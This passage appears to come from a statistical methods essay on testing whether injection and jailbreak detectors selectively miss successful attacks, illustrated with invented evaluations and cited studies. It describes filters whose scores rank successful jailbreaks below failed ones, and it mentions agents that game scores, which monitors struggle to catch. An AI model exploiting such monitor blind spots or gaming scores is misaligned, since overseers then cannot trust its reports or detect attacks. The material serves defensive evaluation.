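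These results show that a detector's flags are not always independent of whether an attack succeeds. PIShield's average score on Qwen was 0.594 for successful attacks and 0.856 for failed ones, so at many thresholds it would probably flag the successful ones less often. Evaluators should look for this selective evasion and report recall among successful attacks.

But Gupta and Tembey could find the difference only because they also scored the failed attacks. They recommend reporting detection of injections and detection of successful attacks separately, and neither number can replace the other. Similarly, recall of 0% among successful attacks is a legitimate result, but readers also need to know how many attacks succeeded, how uncertain the estimate is, and the detector's overall flag rate. Without the flag rate, they can't calculate 1 − *f*.

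Failed attacks can also matter. An attacker who succeeds one time in ten will usually fail several times first, and a flag on any of those failures could alert the operator. Ten attempts have about an 18% chance of producing at least one flag if the flag rate is 2%, and about a 94% chance if it is 25% (calculated, assuming attempts are flagged independently). An operator who reviews or suspends accounts after a flag therefore gets some protection from flags on failures, and recall among successes doesn't measure that protection.

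### What zero out of 20 establishes

The detector's observed recall among successful attacks in the invented evaluation is 0%, but its true recall could be higher. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a treatment has caused no complications so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) explains the standard solution for an audience of surgeons, who were reporting series of operations with no deaths or serious injuries.

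Let *p* be the true recall and *n* the number of successes. If successes are flagged independently of each other, the probability of seeing no flags is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability shrinks as *p* grows, so there is a value of *p* at which it falls to 5%. Any higher recall would give a zero less than one time in twenty. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the exact upper limit:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

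For 20 successes this is 13.9%, so the evaluators can say with one-sided 95% confidence that the detector catches less than about 14% of successful attacks of this kind.

The rule of three approximates the same calculation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. The equation therefore reduces to *np* = 3, which gives a limit of about 3/*n*. Eypasch takes the rule from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and recommends it for samples above 30, although it is already close at 20.

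| Successes, none flagged | Exact upper limit on recall | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 2% |

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the formula for any confidence level, with the chosen error rate in place of 0.05. At 90% confidence, the upper limit for 20 unflagged successes is 10.9%. A two-sided 95% interval puts 2.5% in each tail and has an upper limit of 16.8%, so evaluators should say whether they are using a one-sided limit or a two-sided interval.

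They also need the exact formula, or something like it, because the bootstrap fails here. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed data, so if none of the 20 successes were flagged, every resample also contains no flags and the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

The upper limit of 14% is close to the best case for the detector, because the event being counted is a catch. In surgery, the event is a complication, so the upper limit is the worst case compatible with the data. An operator who used 14% in a risk calculation to be careful would overstate the protection.

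Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn more generally against using such limits in later decisions in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. They prefer a Bayesian estimate that starts from what is already known about the event, partly because priors meant to be neutral can give different results. For 0 out of 20, a prior that treats every recall from 0% to 100% as equally likely gives an average estimate of 4.5%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 2.4% (both calculated).

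Whichever of these methods the evaluators use, the results show that the detector catches few successful attacks at this threshold, so the operator shouldn't rely on it alone. They don't establish selective evasion, because the 2% recall expected under independence is well inside the range from 0% to 14%.

Carter and Woolson also use the formula in reverse, to find how large a sample must be for a zero to rule out a given rate. To put the upper limit below 2%, evaluators would need 149 successes with no flags. At a success rate of 10%, this means about 1,490 attempts instead of 200. (This treats the 2% as known exactly, although it is itself an estimate from only 4 flags.)

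Comparing how well different hypotheses predict the zero also shows how little it contributes. A zero is strong evidence only when at least one of the hypotheses makes it unlikely. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes this comparison for safety tests in which a model gives no harmful answers. Suppose a test of 520 prompts finds no harm, and the true harm rate is either 0.1% or half that. The clean result is 77% as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it barely favours either. If the two rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the same result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate.

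In the most extreme form of selective evasion, the detector never flags a successful attack, so 0 flags in 20 successful attacks is certain. If flagging is independent of success, a 2% flag rate gives the same result with a probability of about 67%. The observation therefore favours complete evasion over independence by a factor of only 1.5, and favours any milder form by less. If the detector had flagged a quarter of all attempts, the same result would have favoured complete evasion by a factor of more than 300.

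## Testing whether successful attacks evade detection more than chance

The comparison of likelihoods assumed that the detector's flag rate was 2%, but the evaluators know only that it flagged 4 of 200 attempts. Fisher's exact test doesn't require an assumed rate. It treats the table's totals as fixed and uses only the information about which attempts the detector flagged.

### Fisher's exact test, step by step

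The invented evaluation has *N* = 200 attempts, *S* = 20 successes and *F* = 4 flags. With these totals fixed, the number of flagged successes, *X*, determines the other three cells. For example, if *X* is 0, all 20 successes went unflagged and all 4 flags fell on failures. The expected value of *X* is *E* = 0.4, as calculated earlier.

If flagging is independent of success, any set of 4 attempts is as likely as any other to be the flagged set. The probability of a result is then the share of these sets that produce it, so finding it is a matter of counting. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. There are C(200, 4) = 64,684,950 ways to place 4 flags on 200 attempts. To end up with *x* flagged successes, *x* of the flags must fall on the 20 successes and the rest on the 180 failures, which gives the hypergeometric formula:

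P(*X* = *x*) = C(*S*, *x*) × C(*N* − *S*, *F* − *x*) / C(*N*, *F*)

For *x* = 0 the numerator is C(180, 4) = 42,296,805, so the probability is 65.4%. (The earlier figure of 67% was for a flag rate of exactly 2%, where the number of flags could vary.)

The last step is to add up a tail. The p-value is the probability, under independence, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Selective evasion means too few flagged successes, so evaluators testing for it add the probabilities from zero up to the observed count. To test for the opposite, that the detector favours successful attacks, they add from the observed count upwards. Only five results are possible here (all calculated):

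| Flagged successes | Probability | p-value for selective evasion | p-value for the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.4% | 0.65 | 1 |
| 1 | 29.6% | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 4.7% | 0.997 | 0.051 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.9999 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.007% | 1 | 0.00007 |

By convention, researchers reject independence if the p-value is at most 0.05. The evaluators got the result in the table that most favors selective evasion, and its p-value is 0.65. This test therefore could not have detected selective evasion, regardless of which attacks received the 4 flags. A rejection was possible only in the opposite direction, with 3 or 4 flagged successes.

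A two-sided test checks for a difference in either direction. One common version doubles the smaller tail probability, and another sums the probabilities of all results no more probable than the observed one. Both give a p-value of 1 here, with the doubled value capped at 1. A one-sided test suits the claim that successful attacks evade the detector, provided the evaluators chose that direction before looking at the results. If they would also have reported a detector that flags successful attacks more often than failed ones, as Rassul and Rashid's trap-based detector does, they should use a two-sided test.

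### Whether another test would help

Fisher's test is conservative with small counts because its p-value can take only a few values. If none of them is just below 0.05, the test rejects a true null hypothesis less than 5% of the time. *On the incorrect use of Carlisle's method for dichotomous variables* (2022), a critique of how some researchers look for fabricated data in clinical trials, calculates the size of this effect for two groups of 100 patients, where every patient has a 5% chance of some outcome. Over all 10,201 possible tables, weighted by their probabilities, the average p-value from Fisher's test is 0.67, compared with 0.5 if p-values could take any value between 0 and 1. A high p-value from a table with few flags is therefore normal, and isn't evidence that the detector flags successes and failures at the same rate.

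The p-value from the chi-square test, a common approximation for larger tables, averages almost exactly 0.5 in the same example. But the test is unreliable when expected counts are small, and a common rule of thumb requires an expected count of at least 5 in every cell. For the invented evaluation, the one-sided p-value calculated without a continuity correction is 0.25, while the exact value is 0.65.

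A simpler adjustment is the mid-p-value, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. This lowers the p-value for the invented evaluation to 0.33. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) describes mid-p tests as a balance between exact tests, which reject too rarely, and approximate tests, which often reject too much. The paper compares tests on paired data, such as the same patients before and after a treatment, so it supports the general approach more than its use on this table.

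Barnard's test and Boschloo's test don't assume that both sets of totals are fixed. In most evaluations the number of flags isn't fixed, because the operator only chooses a threshold. Barnard's test fixes one set of totals, such as the numbers of successes and failures. It calculates the p-value for every flag rate that successes and failures could share, and takes the largest. Boschloo's test does the same but uses Fisher's p-value to decide which tables count as more extreme, and it is at least as powerful as Fisher's test. Statisticians still disagree about whether to fix both sets of totals. Defenders of Fisher's approach argue that the totals alone contain almost no information about whether success and flagging are related, so fixing them loses little.

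The choice between Fisher's and Boschloo's tests makes no practical difference for the invented evaluation. Boschloo's p-value can't exceed Fisher's 0.65, and it is at least 0.43, the value given by a common flag rate of 3%.

In theory, one can also use a random number to fill the gaps between possible p-values, so that the test wrongly rejects exactly 5% of the time. Here, it would have to reject in about 7.6% of the cases where no success was flagged, since 0.076 × 0.654 = 0.05. Even if successful attacks always evaded the detector, the test would find this only 7.6% of the time. *Minimally Discrete and Minimally Randomized p-Values* (2026) proposes versions of the mid-p-value and the randomised p-value that improve on the usual ones, mainly for use as inputs to later calculations. But a better test can't fix the main problem in the invented evaluation, which is that 4 flags contain very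 little information.

### The smallest attainable p-value

Before evaluators know which attempts the detector flagged, they can work out whether a test could detect selective evasion. They need only the total numbers of attempts, successes and flagged attempts. The strongest possible evidence of evasion is zero flagged successes, and the hypergeometric formula gives the p-value of that result from these totals.

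To see what this depends on, imagine placing the flags one at a time. The first misses every success with probability (*N* − *S*)/*N*, which is 1 − *s*. The second misses with probability (*N* − *S* − 1)/(*N* − 1), which is nearly the same if there are many attempts, and so on for all *F* flags. The product is about (1 − *s*)^*F*. When *s* is small, 1 − *s* is close to exp(−*s*), so the product is about exp(−*sF*). And *sF* is the expected number of flagged successes, *E*:

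smallest attainable p-value ≈ exp(−*E*)

For the invented evaluation, exp(−0.4) is 0.67, close to the exact 0.65. The approximation is always slightly too high and gets worse as the rates grow, so evaluators should use the exact formula for borderline cases.

Setting exp(−*E*) equal to 0.05 gives *E* = 3.0. If both rates are small and the evaluators expect fewer than about three flagged successes, they can't reject independence even if none of the successes were flagged. A two-sided test that doubles the smaller tail requires an *E* of about 3.7, and a mid-p test about 2.3. With 200 attempts and 20 successes, an exact calculation shows that the detector would have to flag at least 27 attempts (*E* = 2.7) before zero flagged successes gave a p-value below 0.05.

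Statisticians have used this idea for decades when testing many hypotheses at once. In *Significant Subgraph Mining with Multiple Testing Correction*, Sugiyama, Llinares López and colleagues (2014) looked for structures that occur more often in one class of graphs than another, such as parts of molecules that are more common among active drugs. There may be billions of structures, each with its own two-by-two table. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which makes it nearly impossible for any of them to pass. But many structures are so rare that even the most one-sided table possible wouldn't be significant. Tarone showed in 1990 that researchers can leave these untestable hypotheses out of the count, because a test that can never reject can't produce a false positive.

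The smallest attainable p-value matters when evaluators compare several detectors on several models. Suppose they test 12 combinations, and the smallest attainable p-value is above 0.05 for 8 of them and below 0.001 for the other 4. The Bonferroni correction sets the threshold at 0.05/12, or 0.0042. Tarone's method divides by 4, because only those 4 tests could reach significance, and sets the threshold at 0.0125. A p-value of 0.008 would therefore be significant under Tarone's method but not under Bonferroni's.

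Zhu and Guo (2017) note that Tarone's method lacks α-consistency. It may fail to reject a hypothesis at one significance level but reject it at a stricter one, because the stricter level can make more of the other tests untestable and so reduce the number to correct for. They cite two modified versions that address this.

*Multiple Test Functions and Adjusted p-Values for Test Statistics with Discrete Distributions* (2014) calls a similar screening "Step 0" because researchers could do it before collecting any data. Evaluators usually don't know the totals that early in an attack evaluation, but they can estimate them from a small pilot. They can also screen after the run, as long as they use only the totals.

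Evaluators need to calculate the smallest attainable p-value for the direction they are testing. When successes are the minority, it's much easier to show that a detector favours them than that it misses them, as the table of five possible results illustrates. Sugiyama and colleagues use the smaller of the two extreme probabilities, which is right for their purpose. In the invented evaluation that would be 0.00007, but only a detector that favoured successes could produce that value. The smallest attainable p-value for selective evasion is 0.65, so an evaluator who relied on the 0.00007 would wrongly think the test was highly sensitive to evasion.

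### Odds ratios with a zero cell

A p-value doesn't show how large a difference is, so evaluators usually report an odds ratio as well. In the invented evaluation, the odds of a flag are 0/20 among successes and 4/176 among failures, so the odds ratio is zero. That looks like complete evasion, but the usual formula for a confidence interval fails because it uses the logarithm of the odds ratio and the reciprocal of every cell count, which are undefined at zero.

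A common remedy, the Haldane correction, adds 0.5 to each of the four cells:

odds ratio = (0.5 × 176.5) / (20.5 × 4.5) = 0.96

The standard error of the log odds ratio is the square root of 1/0.5 + 1/20.5 + 1/4.5 + 1/176.5, or 1.51. Going 1.96 standard errors either way on the log scale gives a 95% interval for the odds ratio of about 0.05 to 18 (all calculated). The data are therefore compatible with successful attacks having anywhere from a twentieth to 18 times the odds of a flag.

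The estimate of 0.96 comes almost entirely from the correction, so it is not good evidence for independence. Adding 0.25 to each cell instead of 0.5 would give 0.51. Evaluators with a zero cell should report the interval and the four counts, and treat the point estimate as nearly meaningless. They can avoid the correction by calculating an exact interval from the hypergeometric distribution. Here that interval runs from 0 to about 14.

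The same correction has little effect on the odds ratio when all the cells are reasonably large. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses it with Fisher's test in a study of 90 trials. In each trial, a file in the agent's workspace could run untrusted code during an ordinary task. The code ran in 10 of the 29 trials where the agent had explicitly recognised the danger and in 52 of the other 61. These counts give an odds ratio of 0.091 without the correction and 0.097 with it.

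### How many attempts a test needs

With an *E* of 3, the evaluators can reject independence only if they see no flagged successes. They would often see at least one, even if successful attacks were harder to detect. If the detector flags successes at half the rate expected under independence, the average count is 1.5 and the chance of seeing none is only about 22%.

This percentage is the test's power, the probability that it rejects independence when a real difference of a given size exists. The table shows the power of a one-sided test at the 5% level when the detector flags 2% of attempts and 10% of attempts succeed. The calculations use the Poisson distribution, which approximates the hypergeometric well when both rates are low.

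| *E* | Attempts | Most flagged successes that still reject | Power if the count is halved | Power if the count falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 200 | none | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 1,500 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 5 | 2,500 | 1 | 29% | 91% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 4 | 44% | over 99% |
| 20 | 10,000 | 12 | 79% | over 99% |

Researchers often aim for 80% power. To detect a halved count with that power, evaluators need an *E* of about 20, which means about 10,000 attempts at these rates. Near-total evasion is much easier to find, and 2,500 attempts would probably be enough.

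Since *E* equals *N* × *f* × *s*, evaluators can also raise it by increasing the flag rate *f* or the success rate *s*. At a threshold where the detector flags 20% of attempts, an *E* of 20 takes only 1,000 attempts. Evaluators could also raise the success rate by attacking a more vulnerable model. But the results may not apply to the original threshold or model, because successful attacks may evade a detector at one threshold and not at another, and attacks that work on a vulnerable model may look different from those that work on a robust one.

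If judging which attempts succeeded takes most of the effort, evaluators can test the same question with fewer judgments. They can run all 10,000 attempts but judge only the roughly 200 flagged ones and a random sample of 1,000 unflagged ones, about 1,200 in total. Sampling only from the unflagged attempts doesn't bias the odds ratio, because it reduces unflagged successes and unflagged failures in the same proportion. In the halved-count case, the standard error of the log odds ratio would grow by only about 5% (calculated), because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of flagged successes.

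Biswas's result for the smaller Prompt-Guard-2 detector on the 7B model shows how a low *E* weakens the test. The detector flagged 3 successful attacks against an *E* of 4.5. The chance of 3 or fewer is 27%, which is the one-sided p-value from Fisher's test. Two flagged successes would have given a p-value of 0.10, so only a count of 0 or 1 would have rejected the null hypothesis. If the detector had really flagged successes at half the expected rate, the test would have found this only about 30% of the time (all calculated).

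The larger Prompt-Guard-2 detector fired more often on the same attacks and the same model, which raised *E* to 38.1 and made the test much more sensitive. It flagged 34 successful attacks, giving a one-sided p-value of about 0.16. Any count up to 31 would have led to rejection, so the test would almost certainly have detected a halved count, but it could have missed a smaller difference.

### A filter that successful attacks did evade

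In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) provide a case where the test has enough information to give a clear answer. They studied filters that use a model's internal activity to estimate how harmful a request is before the model answers. Developers usually validate such filters by checking that they separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Luo and colleagues asked whether a filter that does this well also catches successful jailbreaks.

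The experiment used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a public test collection. Each request was tested both on its own and inside one of five standard jailbreak templates. Each template appeared equally often with harmful and harmless requests, so a filter couldn't tell them apart by recognising the template. The target was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a separate model, Llama Guard 3, judged whether its answers were harmful.

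The main filter inserts a short learned marker at a fixed place before the user's text and measures the model's attention to the marker. A classifier trained on a separate set of harmful and harmless prompts converts these measurements into a score. Luo and colleagues generated all the answers without the marker or any blocking, so the filter couldn't affect which attacks succeeded.

The templates raised the share of harmful requests that Llama answered harmfully from 5% to 27%. They also made the requests look safer to the filter, whose AUROC for telling harmful from harmless requests fell from 0.936 to 0.803, which is still reasonably good. But when Luo and colleagues compared the 27 successful jailbreaks with the 73 failed ones, the AUROC was 0.220 (95% interval 0.109 to 0.343), meaning that a random successful attack got a higher harmfulness score than a random failed one only 22% of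 the time.

They then set the blocking threshold using harmless prompts, aiming for false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The counts below are reconstructed from the published percentages, and *E* and the one-sided p-values are calculated:

| Target false-positive rate | Achieved | Successes blocked | Failures blocked | *E* | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | not given | 0 of 27 | 0 of 73 | 0 | 1 |
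| 5% | 5.7% | 4 of 27 | 31 of 73 | 9.45 | 0.008 |
| 10% | 11.1% | 8 of 27 | 59 of 73 | 18.1 | 0.000003 |

At the 5% setting, the filter blocked four successful attacks, compared with about nine expected if blocking were independent of success. A two-sided test also rejects independence, with a p-value of 0.010 or 0.016 depending on the version. The odds ratio is 0.24, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.75, so successful attacks were clearly less likely to be blocked, but how much less is uncertain. Luo and colleagues report that the block rate was 27.7 percentage points higher for failed attacks than for successful ones, with an interval of 8.8 to 44.8.

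At the 1% setting, the threshold was above every score in the set, so the filter blocked nothing. Evaluators who tested only this setting could not have found the evasion, even though the attacks and the filter's scores were the same as in the other two rows.

This is good evidence that successful attacks evaded this filter on this model, though it rests on only 27 successes. Llama Guard 3 may also have mislabeled some of the answers. A second judge, Qwen3-14B, labeled only 14 answers as successes, all among the 27, but the AUROC was 0.220 with its labels too. Luo and colleagues also generated five new answers to each request to check whether the result depended on which answers happened to be sampled, and got AUROCs between 0.202 and 0.252 under three ways of combining the outcomes.

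Part of the effect comes from differences between the templates, since some produced both lower scores and more successes. After the researchers adjusted for each template's average, the AUROC rose to 0.333 (interval 0.236 to 0.444), so the effect was weaker but the AUROC was still clearly below 0.5. They also tested whether the effect differed between templates, but gave the non-significant result no weight because a simulation showed the test would reject about 16% of the time whether the effect was the same in every template or fully reversed in one. Instead, they reported that successful attacks had the lower average score in all five templates.

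The effect was less consistent on other models. With the same filter scores and requests, the AUROC was 0.163 on a Qwen model, although only 10 attacks succeeded there. On a Mistral model it was 0.491, so there was no sign of evasion. The Mistral model answered 68 of the 100 plain requests harmfully, which left little room for the templates to increase that number.

Whether successful attacks evade detection more than failed ones also depends on the detector. Llama Guard 3, used to filter prompts instead of judging answers, recognised harmful requests in templates about as well as the main filter (0.840). But its AUROC for separating successful from failed attacks was 0.507, about chance, even though the same jailbreaks selectively evaded the main filter.

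Luo and colleagues hypothesize that the templates weaken the signals a harmfulness filter relies on and separately change whether the model complies. This can't be the whole explanation, because the five plain requests that succeeded also tended to score lower than those that failed. The model's internal activity contained information about success, since a classifier trained on actual outcomes using the same measurements reached an AUROC of 0.930 on held-out requests.

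The filter was still of some use, because it blocked successful jailbreaks more often than harmless prompts. At the 5% setting, it reduced the number of successful jailbreaks from 27 to 23. Blocking 5.7% of prompts at random, the rate at which the filter blocked harmless ones, would have stopped about 1.5 of the 27 on average, so the filter stopped about 2.6 times as many. It blocked failed attacks even more often, at about 7.5 times the random rate (calculated).

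Selective evasion also explains only some of the successful attacks that the filter missed. Luo and colleagues attribute 53% of them at this setting to prompts the filter would have missed even without a template, and 23% to the templates lowering scores in general. They attribute the remaining 24%, about five extra successful attacks, to the filter ranking successes below failures. The two-by-two table gives the same share, since *E* minus the observed count is 9.45 − 4 = 5.45, which is 24% of the 23 missed.

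An operator needs to be careful about what passing the filter means. Of the attacks in templates, 27% succeeded before filtering, compared with 35% of those that passed, because the filter removed a larger share of the failures than of the successes. When an equal number of harmless prompts in the same templates is added, the harmful share of what passes is only 0.7 percentage points higher than under random blocking, compared with 8.4 points when every prompt is an attack.

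## What can make the test result misleading

Evaluators may mistake a high p-value, such as the 0.65 in the invented evaluation, for evidence of independence. A low p-value can also mislead, because Fisher's test may reject independence when the attempts mix different kinds of attack or when many of them repeat the same attack.

### A high p-value is not evidence of independence

Medical researchers have often mistaken a high p-value for evidence of no difference. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) object to calling trials with p-values above 0.05 "negative", because the word implies that the trials showed there was no difference. One of their examples is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. A calculation reported with the trial suggested that it needed 1,800 patients, but it had only 100, which gave it a 5% chance of detecting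 a worthwhile difference. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

Many small studies can miss the same effect. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only 5 found a statistically significant benefit, but the combined results showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Several small evaluations of one detector could miss selective evasion in the same way.

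Yang (2026) got a non-significant result and handled it more carefully in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. Operators often put several checks in front of an agent's actions and assume that the checks' errors are independent. If a set of rules misses 13.4% of dangerous actions and a language model acting as a judge misses 10.5%, then under independence only about 1.4% would get past both. Yang tested this assumption with 174 text-matching rules and four judges on 560 actions that should be blocked. Yang's two-by-two tables cross "the rules missed it" with "the judge missed it" instead of success with flagging, but the mathematics is the same.

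The checks could also refer an action to a human. Yang counts a referral as a catch under the primary definition and as a miss under the strict one. Under both definitions, Fisher's test showed no significant association in any of the four pairings of the rules with a judge. Yang then ran an equivalence test to see whether the data supported independence.

### Equivalence tests

*Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero unless researchers measure the whole population. But a test can rule out differences large enough to matter. Researchers first choose the smallest difference they would care about. In back pain studies, for example, they may use 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale, the point at which patients say they feel slightly better. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) recommends making this choice in advance.

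An equivalence test then reverses the usual burden of proof, because its null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least as large as the chosen one. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends using two one-sided tests. If the acceptable range for an odds ratio is 0.5 to 2, one test checks whether the data rule out values of 0.5 or less, and the other checks whether they rule out values of 2 or more. Researchers can claim equivalence only if the data rule out both.

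A simpler way to do the same calculation is to check whether the entire 90% confidence interval lies inside the range. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) explains that if it does, both tests reject at the 5% level. (The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.) For the invented evaluation, the 90% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.08 to 11, using the Haldane correction, so the data are far from showing equivalence. At the same flag and success rates, evaluators would need about 10,000 attempts for an 80% chance of passing both tests, even if the true odds ratio were exactly 1 (both calculated). They would need about as many to detect a halved count.

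Yang had registered a range of 0.50 to 2.00 before running the equivalence test. These are the 90% intervals for the odds ratio between the rules' misses and each judge's misses:

| Judge | Primary definition | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.31 to 10.02 | 0.70 to 2.74 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.56 to 2.32 | 0.81 to 2.61 |
| Claude Opus | 0.37 to 1.79 | 0.34 to 1.62 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.36 to 1.35 | 0.51 to 1.59 |

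Only one of the eight intervals, for Claude Sonnet under the strict definition, lies inside the equivalence range. Its p-value for equivalence was 0.046, but correcting for testing four pairs raised it to 0.184. Yang therefore concludes that the study detected no association but did not establish independence. Under the primary definition, three of the four intervals were so wide that they would not have fit inside the range even if the odds ratio had been exactly 1.

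Yang wrote the registration after analysing an earlier set of judge verdicts, so it wasn't blind. One odds ratio from that analysis, 2.19, was already outside the range, but Yang kept the range.

Yang also registered a second range, which required the correlation between the two checks' misses to be between −0.30 and 0.30. All four pairs passed, but so did a pair of judges that clearly tended to miss the same actions, with an odds ratio of 8.5. Yang had included pairs of judges as a control to catch this kind of problem, and discarded the second range.

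A correlation is an especially poor choice for a detector that rarely fires. In the invented evaluation, the detector missed every success, but the correlation is only −0.048 (calculated), so the test would count complete evasion as equivalence. A range in percentage points has a similar weakness, because if a detector flags 2% of failed attacks, its flag rate for successful ones can't be more than 2 points lower. The odds ratio avoids this problem but needs a lot of data.

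Applying Yang's range to Biswas's prompt-injection data gives mixed results. None of the six comparisons there was significant. For the two detectors that fired often, the 90% intervals are (calculated with a normal approximation):

| Detector | 7B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.84 to 2.25 | 0.63 to 1.68 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 86M | 0.45 to 1.15 | 0.75 to 1.88 |

Both detectors pass on the 3B model and fail on the 7B model. Neither pass holds after correction for six comparisons, and nobody chose the range before seeing these data. The passes are weak evidence against a large difference on the 3B model.

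### Power calculated after the result

Some researchers calculate a test's power after getting a high p-value, treating the observed effect as the true one. They hope to show that the test would probably have found a real difference. Hoenig and Heisey found articles in 19 journals recommending power calculations after an experiment. They show that this "observed power" adds nothing, because the p-value already determines it. In a simple one-sided test, a p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to an observed power of 50%. A p-value of 0.16 corresponds to 26%, and 0.65 to 2% (the last two calculated from their formula).

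Using observed power to support independence also misreads the evidence, because higher observed power means a lower p-value. If two evaluations both fail to reject independence, the one with higher observed power has the stronger evidence against it. The usual reasoning reaches the opposite conclusion, that this evaluation better supports independence because it had a better chance of finding a difference and didn't.

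When no successful attacks are flagged, calculating power from the observed odds ratio adds nothing to the test result. If the true odds ratio were the observed value of zero, the detector would never flag a successful attack, and every repetition with the same totals would give the same table. The observed power is therefore 100% if the original result was significant and 0% if it wasn't.

The power figures for a halved count assume an effect chosen in advance, and they are useful for planning. Kaur asks evaluators to report the smallest effect they wanted to detect, fixed beforehand, and their power to detect it. Readers can then see what the evaluation could have found. Hoenig and Heisey object to using even this kind of power as evidence for the null hypothesis. In one of their examples, a non-significant result has a 95% interval from −0.01 to 4.01, although the test had 97% power to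 detect a true value of 4. Someone relying on power would dismiss 4 as unlikely, but the interval includes it. After the test, evaluators should use the interval.

Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) disputes the broader conclusions that people draw from Hoenig and Heisey's article. It defends some uses of power calculations based on observed effects, but agrees that these calculations are often uninformative for a single test.

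Sometimes evaluators should say that the test couldn't answer the question. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, studied whether language models acting as monitors can distinguish agents that game a score from agents that make honest mistakes. The fourth of the paper's five studies collected 300 episodes from a small agent. Its primary test compared exploit attempts with honest failures in which the score also exceeded real progress, but there were only 4 exploit attempts and 1 such failure.

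The monitor's AUROC was 0.75, above the pre-registered minimum of 0.70. But the AUROC was based on only four comparisons, so a monitor giving random scores would do at least as well 40% of the time (calculated, ignoring ties). Kezendirane called the test uninformative. The monitor failed the study's overall criterion anyway, because it flagged 48 of 162 honest failures.

### Tests chosen after seeing the zero

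Evaluators may decide to test for selective evasion only because they noticed that no successful attacks were flagged, and the p-value doesn't account for that decision. If a detector flags successful and failed attacks at the same rate and the expected number of flagged successes is 3, about 5% of evaluations will still have none. If twenty teams ran such evaluations, on average one would get this result, and that team is probably the most likely to write about it.

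Choosing the direction of a one-sided test after seeing the data also makes a false positive more likely, because it gives evaluators two chances to get one. A one-sided p-value of 0.03 should then be doubled to about 0.06.

Testing many subgroups and thresholds makes a false positive more likely. With five attack families, three thresholds and two ways of counting referrals, evaluators can make 30 different tables from the same attempts. Even ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis, would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. The real figure would usually be lower, because tables made from the same attempts overlap and exact tests on small counts often wrongly reject less than 5% of the time, but it could still be well above 5%. Adding attempts until the p-value falls below 0.05 also makes a false positive more likely.

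Yang corrected for multiple tests with the Holm method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, stopping at the first that is no longer significant. This limits the chance of any false rejection to 5%. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026), an experiment on warning labels for messages between agents, used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for six comparisons. This correction limits the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. That is a weaker guarantee, so it usually rejects more hypotheses than Holm does.

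Suppose six tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.030, 0.2 and 0.6, and the significance level is 0.05. Holm rejects only the first null hypothesis, because 0.012 × 5 is 0.06, which is above 0.05. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the smallest p-value with one sixth of 0.05, the second smallest with two sixths, and so on, then rejects every hypothesis up to the last p-value that meets its limit. The fourth is the last to do so (0.030 against 0.033), so Benjamini–Hochberg rejects four. I expect Benjamini–Hochberg to suit a search for detectors that deserve a closer look, and Holm to suit a public claim that successful attacks evade a particular detector.

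These corrections only work if evaluators count every test they tried, including the ones they dropped. It is more reliable to treat the surprising zero as a hypothesis and test it on new attempts, with the threshold, direction and groups fixed in advance. Kezendirane did this after Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite flagged none of 5 episodes containing an exploit that its instructions didn't name. In the planned replication, Gemini again flagged none of 25 new episodes. But two other ideas that looked promising in pilot runs, a checklist for the monitor and extra structured evidence, failed in the pre-registered tests.

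### Mixing different kinds of attack

Even a test planned in advance can give a false signal if it combines attacks of different kinds. Take an invented evaluation with two attack families:

| | Attempts | Successes | Flags | Flagged successes | Expected (*E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 100 | 5 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Family B | 100 | 50 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pooled | 200 | 55 | 22 | 2 | 6.05 |

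The detector flags 20% of both successful and failed attacks in family A and 2% of both in family B, so flagging is independent of success within each family. But when the two families are pooled, it flags 3.6% of successes and 13.8% of failures, and Fisher's one-sided p-value is about 0.03 (calculated). The difference arises because attacks in family B succeed more often and are rarely flagged. Collecting more attempts in the same proportions would only make the p-value smaller.

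Pooling can also hide selective evasion:

| | Attempts | Successes | Flags | Flagged successes | Expected (*E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
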